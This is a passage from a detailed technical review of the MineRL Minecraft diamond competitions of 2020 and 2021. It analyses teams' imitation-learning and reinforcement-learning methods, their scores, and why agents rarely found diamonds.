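| michal_opanowicz | 9.29 | 13.29 | cloning, with a memory |
| NoActionWasted | 16.48 | 12.79 | cloning, with learned action repeats |
| Rabbits | – | 5.16 | ten Q-networks, one for each stage |
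| MajiManji | – | 2.49 | Q-learning on recordings, by subtask |
| BeepBoop | 3.11 | 1.97 | improved versions of the organisers' baselines |

The dashes mark teams outside the published top nine of Round 1. The original plan was to send 15 teams from the main track and five from the imitation-only track to the final, but every team with a score above zero went through. In Round 1, 36 of the 95 teams scored above zero, and 17 beat the organisers' best baseline, which scored 2.94. Two RL baselines, which took their list of actions from the human recordings but otherwise learned by trial and error, scored close to zero (0.42 for Rainbow and 0.11 for PDDDQN).

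Guss and colleagues report that the top nine teams in Round 2 averaged 16.42, compared with 25.84 in 2019. Their average includes two zeros, because only seven teams scored any points, and the score of the disqualified team, cit-ec.de, which is nearly half of the total. Replacing cit-ec.de with the next team, which also scored zero, lowers the average to about 8.4, so the drop from 2019 is about two thirds rather than one third.

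The cit-ec.de team trained a critic network on recordings to estimate how much reward to expect from a picture. A second network marked part of a high-value picture, and the team swapped that part with part of a low-value one. If the marked part contains what makes the picture valuable, the swap lowers the first picture's value and raises the second's. Training rewarded this exchange of values and penalised large marked areas, since swapping the entire picture would also work. The second network learned to outline tree trunks without labelled examples of trees. This doesn't explain how the agent's score rose from 6.40 to 72.51 between the rounds, and Kanervisto and colleagues don't say which rule the team broke.

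### HelloWorld: a method for each stage

The HelloWorld team came from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, Tianjin University and Tsinghua University. In *SEIHAI*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2021) doubted that one network could learn chopping, crafting and mining without forgetting one skill while learning another. So they split the task into five stages and tested several learning methods for them, including cloning, DQfD and Rainbow.

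The tree-chopping agent learns by soft Q imitation learning (SQIL). Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, proposed this method as a cure for the compounding errors of behavioural cloning. SQIL ignores the game's own rewards. Every frame of human play gets a reward of 1 and every frame of the agent's own play gets 0, and the agent then learns by a variant of Q-learning:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s', a')$$

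The logarithm of the sum replaces the maximum in the ordinary Q-learning target. It is a smooth maximum, so the target depends mostly on the best next action but also slightly on the others. When it plays, the agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp Q, so better actions are more likely but others remain possible.

Suppose the agent has wandered off and is facing a wall. No recording shows this exact view, so a cloned agent would have to guess. Under SQIL, all of the agent's actions here have zero reward, but turning around brings a tree into view, and trees appear in the recordings, where every frame has a reward of 1. Some of that value passes back through the target to turning around. The agent learns to return to familiar situations, which cloning can't teach because its training doesn't depend on what an action leads to. Reddy and colleagues found that SQIL beat cloning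 on a range of video games and simulated-robot tasks.

As a SQIL agent improves, more of its own frames look like expert play but still get zero reward, while the same behaviour in the recordings gets a reward of 1. Reddy and colleagues limit this problem by taking half of every training batch from the recordings, so the average reward for expert-like behaviour can't fall below one half. They also stop training once the error levels off. HelloWorld combined SQIL with self-imitation, in which an agent also learns from its own successful play. According to Guss and colleagues, this prevented performance from dropping during training.

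The agent trained first in the separate tree-chopping environment and then in the diamond task. For the second stage, HelloWorld cut off each recording when the player made the first planks, because examples of digging and crafting confused the agent. Mao and colleagues call this step crucial. SQIL on its own was not a strong method for the whole task, scoring 2.94 points as the organisers' best baseline.

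The other four agents are simpler:

- **Wooden pickaxe.** A small network sees only the inventory code, not the picture, and learns by cloning. Its training data consists of the moments at which a player's inventory changed.
- **Stone.** A network learns from recordings with a margin loss, as in the pretraining stage of DQfD. It doesn't practise, partly because nobody can start the game at the moment a player in a recording began to dig.
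- **Stone pickaxe and furnace.** The agent picks crafting actions at random from a short list.
- **Iron ore and everything after it.** The agent mixes the stone agent's choices with random actions, and the random share increases over time. After the iron ore, all actions are random, "in the hope that it can obtain any left items by luck".

HelloWorld could use a short list of crafting actions because it got around the problem with K-means by sorting actions according to whether they changed the inventory. The inventory code is unreadable, but changes in it are easy to detect. For chopping, digging and searching, the team separated the recorded actions that changed the inventory from those that did not and made 30 clusters from each group, so walking did not take up clusters needed for crafting commands. For the two crafting agents, the team kept only the inventory-changing actions and used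 a clustering method that determines the number of clusters automatically.

A selector decides at each frame which of the five agents acts. Switching agents at the first reward would fail, because the game rewards only the first log and a wooden pickaxe takes at least three. HelloWorld used recordings from versions of the environment that reward every log and every stone, so it could count them without reading the inventory. It worked out the smallest number of each that players needed, divided the recordings into five parts, and trained a classifier to recognise the current part. The organisers allowed this because the numbers came from data. They had accepted the same reasoning in 2019, when CDS took its count of logs from the recordings.

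### Where HelloWorld lost its points

Mao and colleagues report how far the final agent got in its 200 test episodes. The last column gives the rates for the 2019 winner after its own team retrained it without limits.

| Item | Episodes out of 200 | Share | 2019 winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 128 | 64% | 86% |
| Wooden pickaxe | 92 | 46% | 71% |
| Stone pickaxe | 61 to 63 | 31% | 64% |
| Iron ore | 14 | 7% | 10% |
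| Iron ingot | 0 | 0% | 2% |

The agent failed to get any logs in more than a third of the episodes. Mao and colleagues blame bad starting places such as deserts, cliffs and water. This can't be the whole explanation, since the 2019 winner also started at random places and failed to get a log in only 14% of episodes. The 2019 winner had the advantage of attacking in every action, which HelloWorld could not do without knowing which numbers meant "attack".

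Random crafting worked surprisingly well. Of the 72 episodes in which the agent had stone, it made both the stone pickaxe and the furnace in 61. The two items are worth 64 points together, so an agent that picked from a list at random, ignoring its observations, earned almost 20 of the 39.55 points. HelloWorld's Round 1 entry had no such agent and scored 19.84. The list had only a few candidates and a wrong choice carried no penalty, so the agent could keep trying until it had both items.

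HelloWorld also searched for iron partly at random, and found ore in 23% of the episodes in which it had both stone tools. The 2019 winner found ore in 15% of the episodes in which it had a stone pickaxe. HelloWorld succeeded only 14 times, so the difference may be chance, but neither team had a good way of looking for iron.

### The imitation-only track

The organisers added a second track in 2020 for agents that learn from recordings alone and never practise. William Guss told Microsoft that running the game is expensive, while anyone with an internet connection can download a dataset. With cit-ec.de removed, entries from this track took second and third place overall.

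The better of the two came from a single entrant, michal_opanowicz, who describes it on the code page, under the name MichalOp, in *Using supervised learning to train an RNN that tries to do something*. It treats the task as classification: the network takes the recent frames and predicts which of the 120 clusters the player's next action belongs to. It processes images with the same kind of deep residual network (ResNet) that the 2019 runner-up team used. An LSTM follows, which carries a memory from frame to frame so that the agent can take into account what it was doing a moment ago. The network trained on the recordings in sequences of 100 frames, or five seconds of play, and kept its memory from one sequence to the next.

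During play, the agent drew a cluster at random according to the predicted probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. Drawing at random had also helped the 2019 runner-up. The agent trained on the iron-pickaxe and tree-chopping recordings. The diamond recordings made it worse, apparently because they were too noisy. In most runs, the agent got as far as a stick or a crafting table.

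NoActionWasted, a team that built on the third-placed entry of 2019, also combined a ResNet with an LSTM and kept only recordings of successful games. Its main new idea was to have the network predict how many times to repeat each action, along with the action itself. Most teams fixed this number in advance, which forces a compromise. A long repeat makes it much easier to keep attacking until a tree trunk breaks, but a camera turn repeated for that long would spin the agent around. With predicted repeats, a single decision could cover much of the chopping, and the agent could still make short movements when it needed them. Guss and colleagues report a significant benefit.

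They also say that the team fine-tuned its network with RL, using the same protections against forgetting as in 2019. The track did not permit any practice, so the fine-tuning presumably played no part in the entry that scored 12.79. The entrant michal_opanowicz scored 13.29, which is hardly better, and reports that the method typically averages between 11 and 16 points over 200 episodes, so luck probably decided which of the two came out ahead. NoActionWasted's design stayed in use longer, since the second-placed team in the 2021 research track built on it.

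The track itself lasted one year. Kanervisto and colleagues write that the organisers dropped it because participants tended to combine imitation with RL.

### What the encoding prevented

The encoding is probably one reason scores fell, but the organisers changed other things at the same time. They gave entrants four days of training instead of the six allowed in 2019, and they altered the game's dynamics for the final. The competition also received fewer submissions, which Guss and colleagues put down partly to the pandemic. Nobody entered the same agent with and without readable actions.

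The closest comparison is between two cloned agents. Amiranashvili and colleagues' agent, built after the 2019 contest, averaged 74.5 points with named actions. The agent from michal_opanowicz used a similar image network and similar recordings, and added a memory, but scored 13.29 with encoded actions. Part of the gap is due to the first agent's easier conditions, because its 74.5 is the best of several runs on textures that the team chose itself. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that much of what looked like learning in 2019 depended on a well-chosen list of actions.

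Guss and colleagues write that the encoding "completely prevented" teams from shaping actions and engineering features. This seems right for action lists like those of 2019. All the valid finalists had to get their actions from data. A method that does this should transfer more easily to a robot or another game than a list of ten actions that all include attacking.

But the entrants still knew that they were playing Minecraft. HelloWorld built one agent for trees and another for stone, and gave its first crafting agent no picture because crafting depends only on what the player is carrying. Mao and colleagues say they divided the task "based on human priors". Rabbits and MajiManji also used the rewards to split the task into stages, as did one of the baselines AIcrowd gave entrants. The organisers had encoded the actions and the inventory, but not the rewards. These arrive in much the same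 order in every game, which helps show when one stage ends and the next begins.

Guss and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that knowledge of the game still influenced the structure of the submissions, for example in the choice of hierarchical methods. They propose that a later contest also train each submission on a different game, with actions and observations encoded in the same 64-number format. A method with a special agent for trees would then be at a disadvantage in a game without trees.

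## 2021: a restricted track, an open track and the first diamonds

The third competition produced the first diamonds of the series, but only in a new division with almost no restrictions. In the restricted division, the best agent scored 76.97 and never got a diamond. The same two teams took the top two places in both divisions, in opposite order, so comparing their scores shows fairly directly how much the restrictions lowered performance.

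### Why there were two tracks

By 2020, a newcomer had to work with actions that people could not interpret, use no more than eight million frames, and write training code that would run unattended on someone else's computer. Kanervisto and colleagues concluded that these rules had limited active participation to people who were highly skilled in RL.

For 2021 the organisers kept the 2020 rules for a research track and added an intro track. Teams in the intro track could do almost anything except modify the game. They could script behaviour, use as much computing power as they liked, and work with readable actions and inventories. They submitted a finished agent, which the organisers tested but did not retrain.

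The organisers hoped people would start in the intro track and move on to the research track. They wrote example agents that ran in a web browser, held office hours and a workshop, and, according to AIcrowd, planned bigger prizes for the research track.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 47 | 95 | 59 |
| Individuals | 1,115 | 707 | 468 |
| Submissions | 662 | 490 | 1,190 |
| Entries above zero before the final, all tracks | 38 | 36 | 55 |
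| Entries above zero, research track | 38 | 36 | 36 |
| New members of the Discord chat server | 445 | 160 | 955 |

Kanervisto and colleagues credit the intro track with the rise in submissions. The number of teams fell by more than a third and the number of individuals was the lowest so far, but each team made about 20 submissions, compared with five in 2020. The research track had 36 scoring entries in both years, so the intro track doesn't seem to have drawn people away from it or sent many new ones to it. Some of the new chat members came for BASALT, which shared the server.

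### The research track

| Place | Team | Round 1 | Round 2 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X3 | 68.12 | 76.97 | seven stages, with a separate agent for each |
| 2 | WinOrGoHome | 10.55 | 22.97 | cloning, with extra weight on key frames |
| 3 | SneakySquids | 22.54 | 14.35 | cloning with a pretrained language model |
| 4 | JBR_HSE | – | 10.33 | RL that chooses among cloned policies |

A dash means the team was not in the published top ten. X3 nearly doubled the best valid score of 2020 and beat the 72.51 scored by the team the organisers disqualified. No other team came close to X3's score. Team PA-P had scored 54.94 in Round 1 but is missing from the final table, and Kanervisto and colleagues don't say why.

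### X3: seven stages from the recordings

X3 came from Tencent AI Lab in Shenzhen. *JueWu-MC* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a hierarchical agent with a "meta-policy" that chooses the current stage and a sub-policy for playing each stage.

The team derived the stages from the rewards in the recordings, counting each rewarded item as one skill. A skill became its own stage if players usually took a long time to earn its reward, while neighbouring skills with short waits were grouped into one stage. For example, finding the first log takes a while, but a player with enough wood can make planks, sticks, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe within seconds, so those four items share a stage.

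The meta-policy is a small network that predicts the current stage from the encoded inventory alone. It learned to do this from the recordings, where the stage of every frame is known. Lin and colleagues write that RL could also have trained it, but that the contest's limits on training were too strict.

| Stage | Goal | Method | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | logs | SQIL with action-aware features | 92% |
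| 2 | wooden pickaxe | ten cloned networks that vote | 96% |
| 3 | stone | DQfD, recordings only | 96% |
| 4 | furnace and stone pickaxe | random choice among three actions | 87% |
| 5 | iron ore | PPO with action-aware features and self-imitation | 46% |
| 6 | iron pickaxe | random choice among three actions | 11% |
| 7 | diamond | as in stage 5 | 0% |

Each percentage covers only the episodes in which the agent had finished the previous stage. Multiplied together, the percentages imply that the agent obtained an iron pickaxe in about 4% of all episodes and averaged about 114 points. That average is well above the official 76.97, so the percentages must come from the team's own tests, in which the agent scored over 100. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to a newer version of MineRL on the contest's servers, which they say hurt many teams. The final also changed the game's dynamics, which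 may have contributed.

X3 ran K-means separately on the recordings of each stage. This largely solves the problem of rare crafting commands getting no cluster of their own, because those commands are far more common within a stage that is mostly crafting. Five clusters were enough for the wooden pickaxe and three for the furnace and stone pickaxe. With only three actions, picking at random worked about as well as a trained network, so the team didn't use a network there.

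### Looking where the action happens

For stages 1, 5 and 7, in which the agent has to find something in the landscape, X3 added a technique it calls action-aware representation learning. The technique relies on each action in a first-person game mainly affecting one part of the picture. Attacking changes the block straight ahead, while turning the camera changes the edges, where new scenery comes into view.

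An image network turns the picture s into a grid of numbers, f(s), in which each cell summarises a region. For each action a, a simple predictor g_a first learns to guess the next grid, f(s′), from the current one. The team then freezes the predictor and trains a mask m, which gives each cell a number between 0 and 1, to minimise this loss:

$$L_m = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g_a((1-m)\odot f(s)) - f(s')\rVert\big] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g_a(m\odot f(s)) - f(s')\rVert\big]$$

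The symbol ⊙ means multiplying cell by cell. The first term is the prediction error after the masked cells are removed, and it falls if the mask covers cells that mislead the predictor. One example is a tree trunk in front of an attacking agent, because the trunk may or may not break on the next frame. Covering every cell would make this error large because the predictor would have no input. The second term, with a weight η of 0.1, pushes the mask to keep so few cells that they alone are not enough to predict the next frame.

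The result is a small mask over the part of the scene where the action's effect is hard to predict. The agent then receives (1 + m) ⊙ f(s), which strengthens the masked cells by up to a factor of two and leaves the others unchanged. When the team checked which pixels influenced the mask, they were objects straight ahead for attacking and the areas that changed most for turning. The method suits a contest with encoded actions because it works without anyone knowing which code means "attack".

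The agent that chops trees combines these features with SQIL, the imitation method that HelloWorld used for the same job in 2020. X3 also replaced SQIL's constant reward with one that increased as the agent approached a state that gives a reward. AIcrowd's ban on bonuses for approaching trees covers only hand-coded functions, and the organisers checked the finalists' code, so X3 presumably derived its rewards from the recordings.

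### Searching for iron

The winners of 2019 and 2020 both had trouble finding iron. X3 trained its searching agent by PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an RL method that John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017. Like IMPALA, it compares each outcome with a prediction, but it also limits how much the agent can change at once. PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

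where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and A is the difference between the actual and the predicted outcome. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, suppose that an agent turned left with a probability of 10% and this went better than expected. Raising the probability increases the objective up to 12% and brings no further gain beyond that. One lucky episode can't overturn everything the agent has learned.

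PPO alone still has to find iron by accident before it has anything to learn from, and it needs many successes to learn reliably. X3 tried to learn more from each success with discriminator-based self-imitation. The agent keeps one memory of episodes where it completed the stage and another of failures. A separate discriminator network learns to tell which memory a frame comes from, and its output is close to 1 for frames typical of success. During practice, the agent gets a small bonus whenever that output is above 0.9 and an equal penalty whenever it is below 0.1.

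If the successful episodes lead through tunnels and the failures mostly stay on the surface, the bonus draws the agent underground long before it sees any ore, and back down if it wanders out. Older forms of self-imitation, like the clipping that i4DS used in 2019, learn only from outcomes that beat the prediction. Lin and colleagues consider this wasteful because the agent ignores the rest of its experience.

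X3 found ore in 46% of the episodes in which it had both stone tools, twice HelloWorld's rate. The same method failed completely on diamonds, which isn't surprising. In its own experiments, the team trained the agent for four million frames, or about 222 full episodes. Even if the agent had been as good throughout as it was at the end, it would have had an iron pickaxe in only about eight of them. Until the agent finds a diamond, the memory of successes stays empty and the discriminator has nothing to compare the failures with.

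### Ten networks and a vote

Making a wooden pickaxe requires the right commands in a workable order, but that order varies between players. Some make sticks first and others make the crafting table first, so a network trained to imitate both gets contradictory examples of what to do with a stack of planks.

X3 therefore filtered the recordings for this stage. It listed the actions that changed the player's state in each recording, in order of first appearance, and threw out every recording that didn't follow the most common list. The team split the rest into ten random subsets and trained a network on each by behavioural cloning. The ten networks voted on every action, so if one had learned an odd habit from its subset, the others could outvote it.

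### What the parts contributed

Lin and colleagues removed the action-aware features, the self-imitation and the voting networks one at a time, and the agent got worse in each case. Removing self-imitation did the least harm, because it mainly helps from the fifth stage on, which many episodes never reach.

The team didn't test the agent without its stages, so the benefit of the hierarchy is unknown. By the success rates above, about 47 of the agent's 114 points came from the furnace and the stone pickaxe, which it crafted by picking from three actions at random.

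X3's agent overtook the earlier agents in the comparison after half a million frames of practice, or about 28 full episodes, and reached 100 points after 2.5 million frames. An agent can't learn much Minecraft from 28 episodes of trial and error, so the winner must have got most of its skill from the recordings, as in 2019.

### Three other ways to use the recordings

WinOrGoHome, from NetEase's games AI laboratory, improved NoActionWasted's cloned agent from 2020. Its most interesting change was to weight each frame by how much the encoded inventory and the tool in hand changed. The team couldn't read the encoding, but a large change marks an important moment, such as crafting or switching tools. Ordinary cloning counts a mistake while walking as heavily as one while crafting, although the agent has about a thousand times as many chances to make up for the walking mistake.

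The team also gave the network the current reward as an input, which helps it recognise the stage, and trained it to predict future reward as a side task. Together with a falling learning rate, these changes brought the score to 22.97, against 12.79 for NoActionWasted. Kanervisto and colleagues don't report how much each change contributed.

SneakySquids, a team from the University of Geneva, started from the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on web text. The rules had allowed such models since 2020. The team removed the below-average recordings and trained the model to predict a player's next action from the last ten seconds of pictures and inventory codes, much as it had been trained to predict the next word. The pretrained model learned faster and scored higher than the same kind of network with random starting weights. It's surprising that training on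 English text helps a model play Minecraft, but the team cites other work with similar findings. The agent scored 22.54 in Round 1 but 14.35 after retraining.

JBR_HSE cut every recording into equal pieces by time, cloned one policy from each piece, and used a Q-network to choose which policy to use for the next few moments. Longer pieces gave better policies but left less of the budget for training the Q-network. The combination did better than cloning alone, but its score of 10.33 was less than the total for a crafting table.

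### The first diamonds

Scores in the intro track were much higher:

| Place | Team | Intro track | Same team, research track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WinOrGoHome | 645.55 | 22.97 |
| 2 | X3 | 442.38 | 76.97 |
| 3 | zhongguodui | 349.97 | 8.84 |
| 4 | MCAgent | 323.82 | 17.70 (Round 1) |

WinOrGoHome scored 28 times as high without the restrictions, and X3 scored almost six times as high. The winning score was still about a third below the average for the human recordings.

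WinOrGoHome's intro agent has almost nothing in common with its research agent. A single network, with no division into stages, learned by PPO. Huanqiu's *AI技术在《我的世界》中挖掘到钻石* (2021), a Chinese news report, describes the approach as pure RL, meaning that it used no human demonstrations. Human knowledge came in through the design instead:

- **Actions.** The team wrote a list of 20 useful actions. It also masked some of them at times, which means that the agent could not choose them when the team's knowledge of Minecraft said they were useless.
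- **Observations.** The agent acted on every fourth frame and saw the last four of these together. It also received the number of each item it was carrying, how many it had collected so far in the episode, and which actions were masked.
- **Reward.** The team replaced the twelve one-time rewards with a more detailed system that guided the agent through the dependencies between items.

It then practised for 2.5 billion frames. That is about four years of continuous play and more than 300 times the research track's budget.

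The best submission's agent got 21 diamonds in 100 episodes. Diamonds are worth 1,024 points each, so they account for 215 points of its average score of 645.55. The other 430.5 must come from earlier items, which are worth 547 points in total. To average 430.5 from those items, the agent must have made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in between 55 and 78 of the episodes. It therefore found a diamond in between 27% and 38% of the episodes in which it had the pickaxe.

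This was the first time that AI had mined a diamond in the competitions. Huanqiu calls it the first time in Minecraft, but the 2019 winners had already reported one diamond in 1,000 episodes with ForgER++. *Align-RUDDER* (2020) also describes an agent that learned from ten demonstrations to mine a diamond, outside the contest but within its limit of eight million frames.

### A script with a learned woodcutter

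X3 took nearly the opposite approach in the intro track. Its agent learned to chop trees by SQIL, but for every other stage it followed a behaviour tree written by the team, a branching set of rules that chooses the next action based on the current situation. The rules used larger hand-made actions such as "attack until the inventory changes or time runs out" and "clear the nearby ore vein". The agent checked for certain colours to recognise some blocks and avoid getting killed.

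According to Kanervisto and colleagues, this agent made an iron pickaxe in 70% of runs and found a diamond in 10%. Those rates would give a score of at least 485, but the official score is 442.38, so they must be rounded or come from other runs. If the agent found a diamond in 10% of the official runs, it could have made an iron pickaxe in at most 62% of them.

The organisers take the intro results as evidence that simple, game-specific engineering can beat more general learning. The comparison between the tracks supports this, but within the intro track, the agent that learned everything beat the one that followed a script.

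### Why one command is hard to learn

The wooden pickaxe shows why a script helps so much. The player has to make a crafting table, place it on the ground, face it, and give the command "craft wooden pickaxe" for a single frame. AIcrowd's example agent for the intro track trains a woodcutter by cloning in under ten minutes, lets it chop for 2,000 frames, and then runs a short script:

1. Craft planks four times, sticks twice, and a crafting table.
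2. Look straight down, clear the ground, jump, and place the table underneath.
3. Tilt the camera up by one degree.
4. Craft the wooden pickaxe and take it in hand.
5. Hold the attack button for 600 frames to dig down to stone.

The third step is there because of a bug that makes crafting fail if the player looks straight down at the table. A programmer who notices this can prevent the problem permanently by adding one line.

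A learning agent has to discover all of this from rewards. It earns nothing for placing the table, and gets the eight points for the pickaxe only if it also faces the table and then happens to choose the right command. Once it has the pickaxe, the same command earns nothing for the rest of the episode. Even an agent that succeeded in all 444 full episodes of its budget would see only 444 useful examples in eight million frames. Cloning has the same difficulty, as UEFDRL found in 2019.

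But a short list of commands can't find a tree in an unknown landscape or react to whatever is in the way. The example agent averages only 8.6 points, and a run that reaches stone earns 35, so at most a quarter of its runs can have reached stone. The weak point is probably the hastily trained tree-chopping part, since the script can't do anything without wood.

### Three explanations for the long wait

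Hundreds of people had worked on the task for three years before an agent in the contest found a diamond. Kanervisto and colleagues say it took so long because important events are rare, the limits are strict, and the simulator is slow.

The intro results partly support the explanation about rare events. In the organisers' data, research-track agents drop off sharply at the wooden pickaxe, while WinOrGoHome's intro agent does not. Masking probably helped, because an agent with fewer alternatives is more likely to find a command by chance. But rare crafting commands can't explain the missing diamonds by themselves, because searching underground is a separate problem. X3's research agent had largely solved the wooden pickaxe, succeeding 96% of the time in the team's own tests, and lost most of its episodes later, while looking for iron and trying to make the iron pickaxe. That pickaxe needs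 three ingots and fuel for the furnace, and random crafting can't produce ore that the agent hasn't mined. In the intro track, X3's script handled every crafting command, and most of its runs with an iron pickaxe still ended without a diamond.

The limit of eight million frames ruled out WinOrGoHome's method in the form that won, but it didn't rule out finding diamonds, as *Align-RUDDER* shows. X3's script, which used a trained agent for only one stage, also found them. More frames don't help every method. X3's research agent used half of its budget in the team's own experiments, and the 2019 winner did no better when its team lifted the limits. Nobody ran WinOrGoHome's intro agent for only eight million frames, or with encoded actions, so it's impossible to tell how much of the 645.55 came from practice and how much from the hand-made actions and rewards.

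The slow simulator matters less directly, by limiting how many settings a team can compare before the final training run. One copy of MineRL runs at no more than 300 frames a second. At that speed, eight million frames take about seven and a half hours, which fits easily into four days of training, but comparing a hundred different settings takes a month of simulation on one copy. Kanervisto and colleagues suggest exploring algorithms more thoroughly in Crafter, a simpler Minecraft-like game that Danijar Hafner introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021). *CrafterDojo* (2025), a set of research tools for Crafter, makes the same case for a two-dimensional game that is quick to run and easy to modify.

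The organisers admit that such tuning fits poorly with the contest's purpose. The cap counts the frames in the final training run but not those a team uses to find good settings beforehand, so a faster simulator would let teams use even more uncounted frames. WinOrGoHome found diamonds in the same slow simulator. Its 2.5 billion frames would have taken 96 days on one copy of the simulator, but NetEase had its own system for training on many machines at once. The research track was for teams without such a system.

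## How far reinforcement learning got without demonstrations

WinOrGoHome found diamonds by pure RL, but it trained for 2.5 billion frames, and the restricted contests allowed only eight million. Within that limit, the best documented pure RL agent scored 8.25, less than the total reward for getting as far as a crafting table.

### Two entries in 2019

The two 2019 finalists that used no recordings both adapted example code the organisers had given every entrant. Elytra started from Rainbow, a version of deep Q-learning that combines several earlier improvements. Milani and colleagues report that the team restricted the camera to one axis and added a little randomness to the environment. Elytra also tried training several value networks side by side and thought this was promising.

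The other entrant, karolisram, started from PPO, the method X3 later used to search for iron. The karolisram agent chose a new action on every frame instead of repeating each one, and picked from a shorter list of actions.

### The baselines of 2020

The organisers' four example agents for 2020, all written by the company Preferred Networks, allow a closer comparison. DQfD and SQIL learned from the recordings. Rainbow and PDDDQN, a simpler related algorithm, used the recordings only to get their list of actions, so they are not strictly pure RL.

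A wooden pickaxe brings an agent's total to at least 19 points, so each average limits how often the agent can have made one.

| Agent | Learned from demonstrations | Score | What the average is close to | Episodes with a wooden pickaxe, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elytra, 2019 | no | 8.25 | a stick (7) | 43% |
| karolisram, 2019 | no | 7.87 | a stick (7) | 41% |
| SQIL, 2020 | yes | 2.94 | planks (3) | 15% |
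| DQfD, 2020 | yes | 2.39 | planks (3) | 13% |
| Rainbow, 2020 | action list only | 0.42 | a log in at most 42% of episodes | 2% |
| PDDDQN, 2020 | action list only | 0.11 | a log in at most 11% of episodes | under 1% |

SQIL scored seven times as high as Rainbow, but both did badly, and the gap was only 2.5 points. Because it had demonstrations, SQIL usually found some wood, while Rainbow usually found none.

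Elytra's version of Rainbow scored about 20 times as high as the 2020 version and beat both baselines that learned from demonstrations. Elytra had adjusted its code for the contest and could read the names of the actions. The 2019 entries therefore used human knowledge, though they used no human data. These score comparisons are loose, but they suggest that having a person choose the actions helped these algorithms at least as much as the recordings did.

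The other direct comparison is in the dataset paper, where Guss and colleagues found that demonstrations helped DQN a lot on Navigate with a reward for progress. They hardly helped on Treechop, where the gain was smaller than the standard deviation of either result. These agents had 50% more practice than the competition allowed. In an early description of the contest, *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019), the organisers concluded that demonstrations would be crucial for the diamond task. But DQN did reasonably well on Navigate without them, so the difficulty seems to come from rare rewards rather than from RL in general.

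### How rarely random play succeeds

An agent that decides by coin toss whether to attack needs 60 heads in a row to break the tree trunk in front of it. The average number of tosses it takes to get a run of n heads is

$$2^{n+1} - 2$$

If the agent tosses the coin on every frame, n is 60, and the average wait is about 3.7 billion years of play. Repeating each decision for several frames changes the picture completely:

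| Each decision lasts | Heads needed | Average wait | Expected logs in eight million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 60 | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ frames | practically none |
| 4 frames | 15 | 262,136 frames | 31 |
| 8 frames | 8 | 4,080 frames | 1,961 |

This is why a simple change, such as repeating actions or including attack in most of them, can determine whether an agent learns anything. karolisram's agent did not repeat actions, so its shorter list of actions presumably made attacking much more common.

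The formula's prediction is close to the result of random play in Treechop. An iron axe breaks a trunk in half a second, or ten frames, for which the formula gives an average wait of 2,046 frames. Random play in the dataset paper got 3.81 logs per episode of about 8,000 frames, or one every 2,100 frames. The match is partly luck, since the formula assumes that the agent always faces a trunk, and Guss and colleagues' random agent chose from a list of ten actions instead of flipping a coin.

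The next obstacle is that a wooden pickaxe takes three logs, but the agent earns a point only for the first. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021), by Kanervisto, Scheller, Schraner and Hautamäki, rewards the agent each time it obtains an item it needs, until it has enough, and also trains a separate agent for each item. The competition's ban on hand-shaped rewards ruled out the first of these fixes.

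Three logs make 12 planks. The crafting table uses four, a batch of sticks two and the pickaxe three, which leaves three, so the agent can make one extra batch of sticks but not a second table. If it stands still with three logs and picks at random among five commands (make planks, make sticks, make a table, place the table and make the pickaxe), it has a 15% chance of making a pickaxe, calculated by working through all the possible orders. In the other cases it wastes too much wood.

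Wood is the main limit for an agent with a short list of actions, since the crafting commands are not especially rare. If each decision lasts four frames, the agent gets 31 logs in the whole budget, spread over 444 full-length episodes. The chance that at least one episode includes three logs is about 1 in 44, and the chance of making a wooden pickaxe anywhere in the budget is about 1 in 300. These estimates are still generous, because they assume that the agent always has a trunk in front of it and the table within reach.

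A learning agent does better than this because it attacks more trees after earning points for a few logs. The scores of Elytra and karolisram are consistent with this explanation. Their agents learned to collect wood and craft something from it, but at least 57% of their test episodes ended without a wooden pickaxe.

### Few teams tried

The contests provide little evidence of how far pure RL can get. None of the valid 2020 finalists whose methods the organisers describe relied on it, and neither did the top four in the 2021 research track. Entrants who wanted to win had no reason to ignore the 60 million frames of human play they were given. The two pure RL entries of 2019 were adjusted baselines, not new methods designed for the task.

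karolisram did have a reward for ignoring the recordings. Milani and colleagues gave this entry the runner-up research prize because it used no human data. They hoped that such prizes would encourage entrants to explore more kinds of solution, even at the expense of the score.

Luck also affected the scores. Another karolisram submission on AIcrowd scored 4.62, compared with 7.87 for the best one. Scheller and colleagues, of the i4DS team, likewise report an average of 40 for their final method but 48 for their best trained agent. With only two entries, each scored on its best submission, a difference of 0.38 points doesn't show whether Rainbow or PPO is better. The winner's 61.61 is too far above both scores to be luck, but the winning agent was also much more elaborate than these two entries, which made small changes to a baseline.

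### Dreamer learns inside its own predictions

Stronger evidence came after the competitions, from DreamerV3, the third version of an algorithm called Dreamer. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues ran it on a modified diamond task with no human data (*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, 2025). They trained ten agents for 100 million frames each, and every agent found at least one diamond during training.

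Dreamer consists of three parts that learn at the same time: a world model, a critic and an actor. The world model learns to predict the game. An encoder compresses each observation into a short code. A network with a memory then predicts the next code from the agent's action, along with the reward and whether the episode will continue. A decoder turns the code back into a picture, which forces the code to keep the important details. Training minimises

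$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + L_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{rep}}$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing the observation and predicting the reward and the end of the episode. The second measures how far the predicted code is from the one the encoder produces from the next frame, and it trains the predictor. The third measures the same difference but trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict. Its weight is small because an encoder could make its codes fully predictable by giving every frame the same code, which would make them useless. Hafner and colleagues also stop reducing the last two terms once they are small enough.

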